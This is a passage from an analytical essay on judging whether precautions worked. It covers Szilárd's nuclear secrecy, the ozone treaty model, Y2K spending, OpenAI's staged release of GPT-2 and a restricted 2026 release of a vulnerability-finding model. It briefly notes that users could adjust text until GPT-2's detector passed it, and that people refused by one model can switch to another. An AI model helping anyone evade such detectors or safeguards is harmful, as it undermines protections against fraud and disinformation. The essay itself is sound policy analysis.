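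## Comparison and modelling: nuclear secrecy, the ozone treaty and the millennium bug

The biologists' moratorium covered almost all open science, so no similar group of laboratories carried on as before to serve as a comparison. Better evidence exists for some other precautions. Historians can use captured German papers to check what nuclear secrecy achieved. Atmospheric scientists have simulated what would have happened without controls on the gases that destroy ozone. Economists can compare countries that spent heavily on the millennium bug with countries that did little about it.

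People concerned with AI risk have long been interested in the nuclear case. AI Impacts, a research group, lists the physicist Leó Szilárd's secret patent on the nuclear chain reaction as an example of early action against a new danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. This section includes the ozone treaty and the millennium bug only to show what modelling and comparison between countries can establish.

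### Szilárd's campaign for secrecy

Szilárd realised in 1933 that if a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, the process could repeat and grow into an enormous explosion. He patented the idea in 1934 and gave the patent to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. Katja Grace examined whether his efforts reduced nuclear risk. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her findings, the patent did not keep the technology secret or interest the military.

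The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 made a chain reaction look much more feasible. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart uses letters, telegrams and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. By March 1939, Szilárd and Enrico Fermi at Columbia University in New York, and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, had separately found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilárd persuaded a reluctant Fermi to delay publication, and his allies won the support of leading British physicists.

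Joliot refused to join them. He disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and thought the news was already leaking into the American press. In April his group published an estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission. German scientists alerted their government, and by the end of the month officials had held a secret meeting on fission and started a project in the war office.

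This failure is the best evidence that secrecy could have mattered, because the effects of publication are visible. It is harder to say how long silence would have delayed the German project. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of each other. But measuring the neutrons was harder than having the idea, and Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were measuring them at the time.

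Szilárd had more success in 1940. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked Fermi to keep the result secret. Louis Turner at Princeton held back a paper that pointed the way to plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. That summer a committee of physicists began screening all American papers on fission, with no government involvement, more than a year before the United States entered the war.

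### Would the graphite result have helped Germany?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water. Fermi's unpublished result favoured graphite. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured a much higher absorption in graphite, and Germany settled on heavy water. Germany's supply came from a plant in occupied Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart suggests that the course of the war might conceivably have changed if Fermi had published.

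For that to be true, German scientists would have had to notice Fermi's figure, change course because of it, find good enough graphite, and turn the resulting reactor into a bomb.

It is uncertain whether the Germans would have noticed the graphite measurements if they had been published. Ord, who thinks secrecy probably forced Germany to rely on heavy water, adds in a footnote that Soviet physicists published accurate graphite measurements in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently missed them. But Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, report that German scientists did learn from an American article in June 1940 that reactors would produce the element now called plutonium.

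The next question is what Fermi's figure would have taught them. Physicists express the chance that a nucleus will absorb a neutron as an area, called the absorption cross-section and measured here in millibarns. Bothe worked it out from the distance that neutrons spread through a sphere of graphite blocks:

σ<sub>a</sub> = 1 / (3N²σ<sub>s</sub>L²)

Here σ<sub>a</sub> is the absorption cross-section, N is the number of atoms per unit volume, L measures how far the neutrons spread, and σ<sub>s</sub> is the scattering cross-section, which reflects how readily they bounce off nuclei. Bothe used 4 barns for scattering, but the modern figure is 4.93. Because σ<sub>s</sub> is in the denominator, his low value made his absorption figure about a fifth too high.

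*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) corrected the wartime figures and found that the Americans had made the same error. The table shows the results. AGX, Speer and AGOT were American graphites, and AGOT was the purest.

| Material | Wartime absorption figure (millibarns) | Corrected figure (millibarns) |
|---|---|---|
| Bothe's Siemens graphite | 9.2 | 7.7 |
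| AGX | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Speer | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| AGOT | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 |

The German graphite was therefore worse than the American kinds even after correction. The German physicist Karl-Heinz Höcker had calculated that a chain reaction could not grow if absorption exceeded 7.8 millibarns, so the corrected figure left almost no margin.

Bothe's more consequential mistake was to attribute to carbon itself absorption that was mainly caused by boron. He had burned some graphite and measured the absorption of the ash to account for impurities, but much of the boron escapes as gas when graphite burns. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, later blamed air between the blocks. Park and colleagues reject this, because just 1% air would have raised the figure from 7.7 to 17.7 millibarns. They also simulated the experiment using the impurities that the German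 physicist Wilhelm Hanle had measured in the graphite, and got a result within 1% of the corrected figure.

Fermi's unpublished value for carbon was 3.0 millibarns, the same as Heisenberg's theoretical prediction. Publishing it would have given Bothe a reason to suspect impurities in his graphite. Hanle came to suspect them anyway in the spring of 1941, and the German Army acknowledged the boron in a review of February 1942. The Army still rejected graphite because it considered purer material practically impossible to make. The claim that ignorance led to this decision therefore fails a hoop test, a condition that an explanation must meet to remain plausible, because it requires the Army not to have known about the boron.

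Publication in 1940 might still have given Germany an extra year to look for purer graphite. Park and colleagues doubt Germany would have found any. The purest graphite came from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. Stronger heating removes most impurities but not boron, and the chlorine treatment that does remove it dates from 1947. Coke of any kind was also scarce, and the steel industry needed it.

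The American programme had similar trouble with its measurements, but unlike Bothe's, it had access to unusually pure coke. In January 1941, two weeks before Bothe, Fermi burned graphite and could not account for the missing boron. Szilárd guessed that it had escaped as vapour, but Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at another graphite company who had measured the boron in a sample, disagreed, much as Bothe would have. The breakthrough came the following winter, when physicists visited a Pennsylvania firm that was using this coke, supplied by a nearby oil company. Graphite made from it brought a test reactor to 0.995 on a scale where 1 means a self-sustaining reaction. In December 1942, Fermi passed 1 with still purer graphite.

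### From a reactor to a bomb

Even a working graphite reactor would have left Germany far from a bomb. Popp and colleagues used the costs, workforce and schedule of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, to estimate what a German bomb would have required. They took Germany's V-2 rocket programme, which cost 2 billion marks, as a guide to what the country's war economy could support. The German nuclear programme cost about 10 million marks in total.

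They conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. Separating the right form of uranium took most of the Manhattan Project's money, and by the end of the war the American separation plants were using nearly 1% of the country's electricity. Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs, but only if it had begun an aggressive, coordinated effort by about mid-1940 and almost everything had gone well. Bothe did his experiment in January 1941, so on this timetable his mistake came too late to have kept Germany from building a bomb.

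Popp and colleagues go further and argue that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than that it tried and failed. The scientists had no realistic design for a bomb, and no one in government asked them for one. Their cost estimates alone cannot support this claim. The historian Mark Walker, whom they criticise, accepts that the Nazi state never made the necessary industrial effort but says its scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Either way, shortages and the Army's demand in the winter of 1941–42 for results in the foreseeable future explain the outcome better than a missing measurement does.

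Grace reached a similar conclusion before this research appeared. MIRI reports her view that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. In practice they may have made little difference, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Szilárd could not have known about the coke or the Army's priorities, so his caution was reasonable. But it also left allied scientists in Britain treating graphite as an unlikely choice.

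### How fast the secrets leaked

Ord's study covers the whole development of the bomb and is more sceptical about secrecy. Turner's withheld paper shows how little time voluntary silence could gain. Turner sent it to Szilárd in May 1940, and by July German scientists had worked out for themselves that plutonium could fuel a bomb. They had help from the June 1940 article, published by a group that had not seen its connection to fission, and that one publication undid much of the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

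Formal security did not work much better against a determined spy service. The Soviet Union had a summary of Britain's secret bomb research by September 1941, at about the same time as American scientists. It later collected perhaps 10,000 pages of material, and Ord cites estimates that spying saved it one to two years. Secrecy itself was also a clue, because in 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that prominent physicists had stopped publishing in the journals and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb.

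Ord estimates that key ideas in the 1940s leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He applies this estimate to a proposal to build more powerful AI systems first and work on safety just before they reach general intelligence. If AI ideas leak as quickly, rivals would be close behind and the leader would have almost no time for that work. Ord therefore argues that safety research has to proceed alongside development.

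The evidence for this comes mainly from one spy service, which had many ideological recruits in the West. Ord accepts this objection but still expects spying to be effective. But Germany and Japan appear to have learned little by spying, so the same secrets were much safer from some rivals than from others.

### A world without the ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs and related gases, and later amendments ended most production.

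Researchers can simulate the atmosphere as it would have been without these controls. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, did so in four steps:

1. They took a model in which chemistry, sunlight, temperature and winds affect one another, so that a loss of ozone changes the conditions that determine further losses.
2. They ran it with the gas levels observed from 1950 to 2004 and compared the results with measurements of the real atmosphere.
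3. They ran it into the future with the controls in place.
4. They ran it without the controls, with production of the gases growing by 3% a year from 1974, and compared the two futures.

In the modelled world without controls, 17% of the ozone present in 1980 was gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The global average ozone level fell below the threshold that defines the Antarctic ozone hole shortly before 2040. By 2065, the midday summer sun at middle northern latitudes caused a noticeable sunburn in about 5 minutes instead of 15.

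Laboratory experiments had established how chlorine destroys ozone, and instruments had recorded both gases for decades. The model reproduced the past well, though it had slightly too much ozone overall, and its Antarctic winter circulation was too cold and lasted too long. A second, simpler model with different chemistry and dynamics gave very similar losses after 2000. Two such different models are much less likely to agree because of the same mistake.

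The estimate's weakest assumptions are about how people would have behaved. Newman and colleagues assumed that no one ever learned CFCs were dangerous and that production kept growing until 2065, even as the ozone layer collapsed. Their 67% therefore measures the effect of the discovery and everything that followed from it, not of the treaty alone. Without a treaty, some countries might have acted on their own, and others would surely have done so once people were getting sunburnt in minutes.

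The projected timing also depends on the assumed growth rate. An earlier study that Newman and colleagues discuss assumed growth of about 7% a year, and chlorine in its model reached a given level in about 2002. With 3% growth, chlorine reached that level in the upper atmosphere in about 2019. The 3% rate was modest, because CFC production had been growing by 12% to 17% a year before 1974.

In the model, ozone loss was roughly proportional to the amount of chlorine and bromine, which makes this uncertainty manageable. Someone who believes governments would have stopped the growth at the level the simulation reached in 2020 can use a loss of about 17% instead of 67%. People can then disagree about how governments would have behaved without disputing the chemistry.

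### Countries that did little about the millennium bug

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairing them before 1 January 2000, and the date passed with little disruption. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reports that advocates of the repairs took this as proof that the repairs had worked, while sceptics took it as a sign that the danger had been small. The lack of disruption alone could not show which view was right.

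The economist John Quiggin compared Australia, which spent $12 billion on preparations, with countries that did almost nothing. In *Mini Y2K on the way* (2005), he points out that those countries were unaffected too, which he considers clear evidence that people had overstated the risk. In a longer analysis, *The Y2K scare* (2005), he judged most of the hundreds of billions of dollars spent worldwide to have been unproductive or at least misdirected.

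But the two groups of countries differed in more than their spending. Those that spent little may have had fewer computers to fail. They could also have benefited from repairs made for other countries, because a software company can send the same update to customers everywhere.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a vulnerable system has a 10% chance of failing if it isn't repaired and a 1% chance if it is. A rich country repairs all 1,000 of its systems and has about 10 failures. A poorer country has 100 systems and spends nothing, but 80 of them receive free updates that companies developed for the rich country, so it has about 3 failures. The poorer country appears to have done better, but without any repairs it would have had about 10 failures and the rich country about 100.

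Testing this explanation would require counts of vulnerable systems in each country, records of who repaired them and when, and the number and cost of failures. Comparing organisations within one country would help, since they are more likely to rely on computers to a similar degree. Quiggin's *Y2K* describes an American report that called the repair programme a success but concluded that small businesses would have done better to "fix on failure", or repair systems only after they broke. This approach may be reasonable for a shop's accounts but dangerous for a power station.

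Quiggin was struck by how little serious evaluation such an expensive programme had received, and 25 years later found that hardly anyone had changed their mind. *A precautionary tale* (2002) had already noted a lack of discussion about whether the spending was justified. It also mentions that organisations ended up with better computer systems, a benefit that counting failures would not capture. That could make some of the spending worthwhile even if the bug was mostly harmless.

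### Using these methods on AI safeguards

An equivalent of the ozone model for an AI safeguard would estimate how many people try to use an AI model for harm, how often they would succeed with and without the safeguard, and how much damage each success would do. It would also have to account for attackers' ability to try another AI model when one refuses them, which has no counterpart in ozone chemistry.

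Suppose 1,000 people attempt a fraud and 5% would succeed with an unprotected model, making 50 successes. A safeguard stops 900 of them. If those 900 gave up, only 5 frauds would succeed. But if 540 of them switch to an equally useful model without the safeguard, 27 of those succeed. The total is then 32, so the safeguard has prevented 18 frauds instead of 45. A developer could use its own logs to measure the share of requests it blocks, but it would need data from other companies or from victims to learn how many people switched.

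Researchers would also need to test such a model against past events. For a common crime like fraud, they could use it to predict the effect of a change in safeguards and then check whether reported losses changed as predicted. They could still run the model for a catastrophe that has never happened, but they could not test it this way, and its answer would depend on guesses about the number and skill of the attackers.

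Comparing companies, as Quiggin compared countries, requires less theory. Researchers would need the date on which each company adopted a safeguard, a common definition of an incident, and the number of incidents relative to each product's usage. Two kinds of spillover would distort the result in opposite directions. If attackers move from protected models to unprotected ones, the difference between companies will exaggerate how much harm the safeguard prevents overall. If companies copy one another's fixes, the difference will shrink and the safeguard will look less useful than it is.

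The graphite case suggests a third approach, finding out what stopped a particular attacker. Seized computers, messages and purchase records could show whether the attacker found elsewhere the information a model had refused to give, and whether they then lacked the materials or skill to use it. Such evidence can take a long time to emerge. The Allies captured about 400 secret German reports at the end of the war, but governments kept documents on the project classified until the 1980s, and for decades many people accepted Heisenberg's account of Bothe's mistake.

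## A single case with outside replications: the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from the internet and announced it on 14 February 2019. When researchers gave it two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a plausible news story featuring a fictional biologist from the University of La Paz. OpenAI published only a small version, saying people might use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale.

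Unlike most success stories, this case allows a comparison, because other people were building similar models. In August 2019, two students published a copy as large as the model OpenAI was still withholding. For more than two months before OpenAI released its own, anyone who wanted to misuse a model of that size could download one.

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and published them from smallest to largest. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and larger models usually write better.

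| 2019 | What OpenAI published | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters, with a technical paper and some code | |
| May | 355 million, with a dataset of outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector | The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington announced Grover, a similar model, and withheld its larger versions |
| June | | A student in Munich announced a full-size copy and planned to publish it in July |
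| August | 774 million, with a model agreement for sharing unreleased models | Students at Brown University published OpenGPT-2, with 1.5 billion |
| November | 1.5 billion, with a better detector | Larger models were already public |

OpenAI did not present this as a four-step plan at the start. Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, traces how OpenAI's wording changed. In its February announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months, but did not promise to publish the full model. It began to use the term "staged release" in May, explaining that the gaps between models would give people time to study them and discuss their effects.

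### Why OpenAI held back

In its February announcement, OpenAI said it feared that people might generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, or automate spam and phishing (fraudulent messages meant to steal passwords and money).

A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane interviewed and calls Cameron, remembered people urging the company not to release the model before the American elections of November 2018. Cameron also recalled generating fake news about Brexit on a laptop in an airport and being startled by how good it had become. But Cameron said the decision was partly symbolic. Staff expected later models to be more dangerous and wanted researchers to get used to holding things back before it mattered. They also worried about being overtaken. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed generating realistic long articles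 among the exciting uses of their own work, and OpenAI wanted to shape the discussion first.

The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that many academics thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate media hype. The press ran a flurry of stories about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", as The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* put it. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was "dangerous now" because it had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8 points.

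The interviews are weak evidence against this charge, because Shevlane conducted them after the backlash. OpenAI's charter is better evidence, because nearly a year before the announcement the company wrote there that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. OpenAI therefore did not invent the concern to promote GPT-2, although it may have welcomed the attention.

### What OpenAI learned in the meantime

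OpenAI gave four outside groups access to the full model. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether people believed its output, and a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how terrorists might use it. A team at the University of Oregon looked for biases, and one at the University of Texas at Austin tested whether the model's text was still detectable after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of texts).

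The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's main account of the episode, reports average scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant, which OpenAI took as a reason to go ahead with the final release. It also means that the 774-million-parameter model, which the public had from August, was about as convincing as the full model OpenAI was still withholding.

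An earlier Cornell study was more worrying. In one group, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the better samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious in general, but it published the 774-million-parameter model in the same announcement. It said that misuse of that model or a partner's findings could change its plans for the full model, but not how bad either would have to be.

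Credibility is a proxy for harm, because a fake article does harm only if someone distributes it and readers act on it. Propagandists could already pay people to write convincing lies, so the relevant question was whether GPT-2 made campaigns much cheaper or larger, which a survey of readers could not measure. The Middlebury team came closer to testing a real misuse. It fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and showed that the resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. The experiment showed that extremists could use the model, but it gave no evidence that any wanted to.

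The main practical product of the delay was a way to detect GPT-2's writing. OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish it from the web pages GPT-2 was trained on, and the classifier caught about 95% of the full model's output. In August, OpenAI had said that a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in real use.

Accuracy of 95% is not enough. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them from a language model, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but also 49,500 of the 990,000 that people wrote, so only about 16% of the flagged posts are machine-written. With 99.9% accuracy, the share would be about 91%.

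Anyone could also download the detector and adjust their text until it passed. OpenAI acknowledged this risk and recommended combining detection with human judgement and metadata, such as information about the account that posted a text. OpenAI also found that larger models' output was harder to detect, and expected the problem to grow.

### The copies

The day after the announcement, Howard estimated that copying GPT-2 would cost around $50,000, or perhaps double that with trial and error. The estimate was based on training the model for a month on ten rented servers, each with eight graphics chips and costing about $5,300 a month. Howard expected that another organisation would need at least a couple of months to succeed.

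Both predictions held up. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size version. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown with no previous experience in language modelling, released a full-size replication. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen et al., 2019) puts the cost of the computing at about $50,000, which Google covered through a programme for researchers.

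Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen built OpenGPT-2 from Grover's code, changing few of its settings. OpenAI had not released its training data, so they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, then removed duplicates and very short texts. They checked the quality of their copy using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. OpenGPT-2 scored similarly to GPT-2 on most of the test datasets, which makes it a reasonable substitute for GPT-2, although perplexity does not directly measure how persuasive a model's writing is.

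The student in Munich was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate who had taught himself machine learning. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy says he spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money on the project, using computers that Google let him use for free. He had already published what was then the largest publicly available GPT-2 model, slightly larger than OpenAI's 355-million-parameter version. He promised to publish the full-size copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

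Leahy then changed his mind, persuaded by other people's arguments rather than by a friendly conversation with OpenAI. By then he had also learned that his copy was worse than the smallest GPT-2 model, so publishing it would have made little difference. He described his decision as mostly symbolic, a signal that researchers should cooperate before someone built something dangerous. His restraint is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's example influenced people, though it provides no evidence that the example kept a capable model out of circulation.

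Shevlane argues that staged release depends on this kind of cooperation, because a laboratory can delay a capability only if everyone else who can build it also waits. AI researchers work for many employers, have no obligations to one another, and publish most of what is needed to copy a model. OpenAI could ask Leahy and the Brown students to wait, but it had no control over their work or over Google's decision to lend them computers.

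### Did misuse follow?

In November 2019, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no one doing it. It admitted that it could not be aware of every threat, and anyone could run the published models on their own computer without OpenAI seeing how they used them.

The lack of detected misuse is stronger evidence against widespread misuse than against a few campaigns. Suppose OpenAI had a 1 in 5 chance of noticing any given campaign. Its chance of missing every one would have been about 1 in 3 if there were five campaigns, and about 1 in 70,000 if there were fifty. So there could have been a handful of campaigns, but the large-scale automated deception that OpenAI had feared is unlikely to have happened, unless OpenAI's chance of noticing each campaign was very small.

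Any propagandists waiting for a model of this size could have used OpenGPT-2, the Brown copy, from late August onwards. No misuse was visible by November, which suggests that OpenAI's continued withholding was not what stopped them. But two months is a short time to plan and run a campaign. Nobody was systematically counting incidents either, so a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time of the release, wrote in *Import AI 375* (2024), an issue of Clark's newsletter, that all the misuses OpenAI had listed did eventually happen, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. The full GPT-2 had been freely available since November 2019. If lack of access to it had been holding people back in 2019, misuse of GPT-2 itself should have become common soon after its full release. Clark's unfavourable verdict is more credible because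 Clark had helped to make and defend the decision.

Clark also explains why the forecast was wrong about timing. OpenAI had asked what an evil version of itself would do with the model, but few groups had comparable skills and resources. Misuse became widespread only when simple interfaces such as ChatGPT let people use the technology without technical knowledge. Even then, Clark thought the most disruptive use had been mass-producing low-grade content to make money, a use that was not on OpenAI's list.

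OpenAI's nine months of preparation may have made the final release safe, but it is more likely that few people wanted to misuse GPT-2, or that those who did found it too unreliable or too difficult to use. The known results of the preparation were a detector that OpenAI considered too inaccurate to use alone and a better understanding of what the model could do. Evidence that a social media company used either to stop a real campaign would make the argument for the delay much stronger.

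The delay may even have encouraged copying. Clark suspects that there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had published the model, because people would have had less desire to prove OpenAI wrong. He names OpenGPT-2, Grover and Salesforce's CTRL as examples. OpenGPT-2 fits this explanation well, since Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that they copied GPT-2 because OpenAI had not released it and they wanted to show how easy it was to copy. Grover is a less convincing example, since its makers were studying ways to detect fake news and also withheld its larger versions.

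The cost of training soon fell so far that no one could have restricted models like GPT-2 for long. Clark estimated that training one would have cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024. The smallest version cost even less. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how a programmer could train it on a single server.

### Who went without

Howard thought a delay had the clear benefit of helping AI researchers keep to a principle from computer security, that someone who finds a flaw should warn those who can fix it before publishing the details. But withholding the model would not stop the attackers Howard considered most dangerous, foreign governments that could easily spend $100,000 on a disinformation campaign. It would mainly affect small organisations and members of the public, who would have fewer tools for recognising such campaigns and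 less understanding of what the technology could do. Howard did not know which consideration should prevail.

Cohen, who was more certain, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because language models were the best tools for identifying text they had generated. OpenAI's finding that detectors became more accurate when trained on the output of larger models partly supports him. But the dataset OpenAI published in May included output from the full model, so researchers could do some of this work without the model itself.

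Restricting access also made it harder for outsiders to check OpenAI's claims about risk. Shevlane found that many researchers objected to being left out because they considered themselves well placed to study the model. OpenAI relied instead on its four partners and its own monitoring. In 2024, Clark conceded that the company had not done enough experiments to support each of its predictions of misuse. It had tested fake news articles, for example, but not impersonation. More outside researchers could have tested the remaining predictions if they had been given access.

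The Brown students' work had a lasting benefit that OpenAI had not planned. They published their collection of web pages as OpenWebText, and other researchers adopted it widely. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month four years later.

### The precedent

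People who defend the release often also claim that it gave AI researchers an example to follow. Clark made this argument in August 2019, and by November it was OpenAI's stated reason for continuing. The company noted that others had released larger models since August, and said it was keeping to its schedule to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process".

Good evidence suggests that the staged release influenced other organizations in its first few months. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided in May not to release a large GPT-2 model after discussing the ethics of doing so. OpenAI reported that Hugging Face and Grover's makers had explicitly adopted approaches similar to its own. In August the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, and explained that this matched the public versions of GPT-2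 and Grover. It probably would not have chosen that size and given that explanation if OpenAI had published everything in February.

Even sympathetic observers had reservations about how OpenAI handled GPT-2's staged release. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, praised the attempt to design a gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Chip Huyen, an Nvidia engineer, thought the release was valuable mainly as a precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group that counted OpenAI among its members, called the release a useful experiment because it had made researchers debate when to publish risky work.

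Later companies kept the idea of waiting but changed most of the details. OpenAI kept GPT-3, its next model, on its own computers and let developers send requests to it, rather than publishing progressively larger versions for people to download. Shevlane argues that this gave the company much more control over the technology's effects than the GPT-2 release. A company that runs its own model can watch how people use it and cut off those who misuse it, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

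In 2022, Stability AI staged the release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in a different way. It first let people use the model online and planned to publish the weights, the learned values that make up the model, later. Solaiman (2023) reports in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that someone leaked them after 12 days. The leak ended the company's control over the timing, much as outside copies had undermined OpenAI's control over GPT-2. Solaiman still considers gradual release a useful option, but warns that it requires protection against leaks and that thorough research on a system's effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

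The term "staged release" has become vaguer as a result. In 2019 it meant publishing weaker models before stronger ones and looking for problems in between. For a model that stays on a company's computers, it can mean starting with a small group of users, leaving out features such as fine-tuning, or expanding access slowly. Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview, a strong model, only to selected organisations fits this broader meaning, but no series of weaker models led up to it.

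Staged release that begins with a weaker model helps only if misuse of that model gives some warning about the stronger one. Staged release that begins with a few trusted users can reveal faults even when no weaker model exists, but those users may behave quite differently from the people a company is worried about. Either approach matters less if a company can already find dangerous abilities before release and block misuse afterwards. People regularly recommend staged release to AI companies, yet Shevlane's dissertation appears to be almost the only detailed study of how it works, and it examines GPT-2, which two students could copy.

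## Measured results of a restricted release: Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find flaws in software and write exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system) better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and software foundations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

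Anthropic has published counts of the flaws since May, and outsiders have examined them. The figures cover the early steps towards reducing successful attacks, but not the last ones.

### The announcement

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, which is known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to have comparable models before long, possibly including some who would not release them safely. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it still needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

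The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In early June, Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that the company was extending the project beyond these first partners.

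Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview publicly, but it hoped to offer equally strong models once it had better safeguards. In a progress report on 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that no company yet had strong enough safeguards. On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with added safeguards. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for versions of its strongest models that block fewer requests.

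When Anthropic restricted the model's release, it had already demonstrated its dangerous ability, whereas OpenAI had mostly predicted how people might misuse GPT-2. Developers had fixed all three flaws that Anthropic described in its announcement. In April the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and found the model stronger than earlier ones but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. A newer version later completed both of AISI's simulated multi-stage attacks, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

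### From flaws found to attacks avoided

The claim is that the restricted release gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools, and that attackers would otherwise have exploited some of those flaws. For this to be true, defenders had to find the flaws, report them to whoever could fix them, and get them fixed. Users then had to install the fixes in time to stop attacks.

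Anthropic (2026) maintains a public dashboard and ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. The counts include flaws found by other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the figures, points out that they exclude flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

| Step | Latest public figure | Main gap |
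|---|---|---|
| Found | 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November; more than 10,000 serious flaws found by partners by 22 May | Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the open-source findings |
| Reported | 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects | 3,225 of the reports had no outside review and may include false alarms |
| Fixed | 629 with a published fix, of which the ledger marks 217 as "fixed" | No full count of partners' repairs to their own products |
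| Installed by users | None | Publishing a fix does not mean that users have installed it |
| Attacks avoided | None | No record of attacks that would have happened |

### How many flaws were fixed

Security firms working for Anthropic judged 6,009 (94.2%) of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be real. The firms reviewed only about a sixth of all the findings, and those judged real include flaws that someone had already reported or that developers do not intend to fix. Anthropic describes the number of fixes as a more reliable measure of impact.

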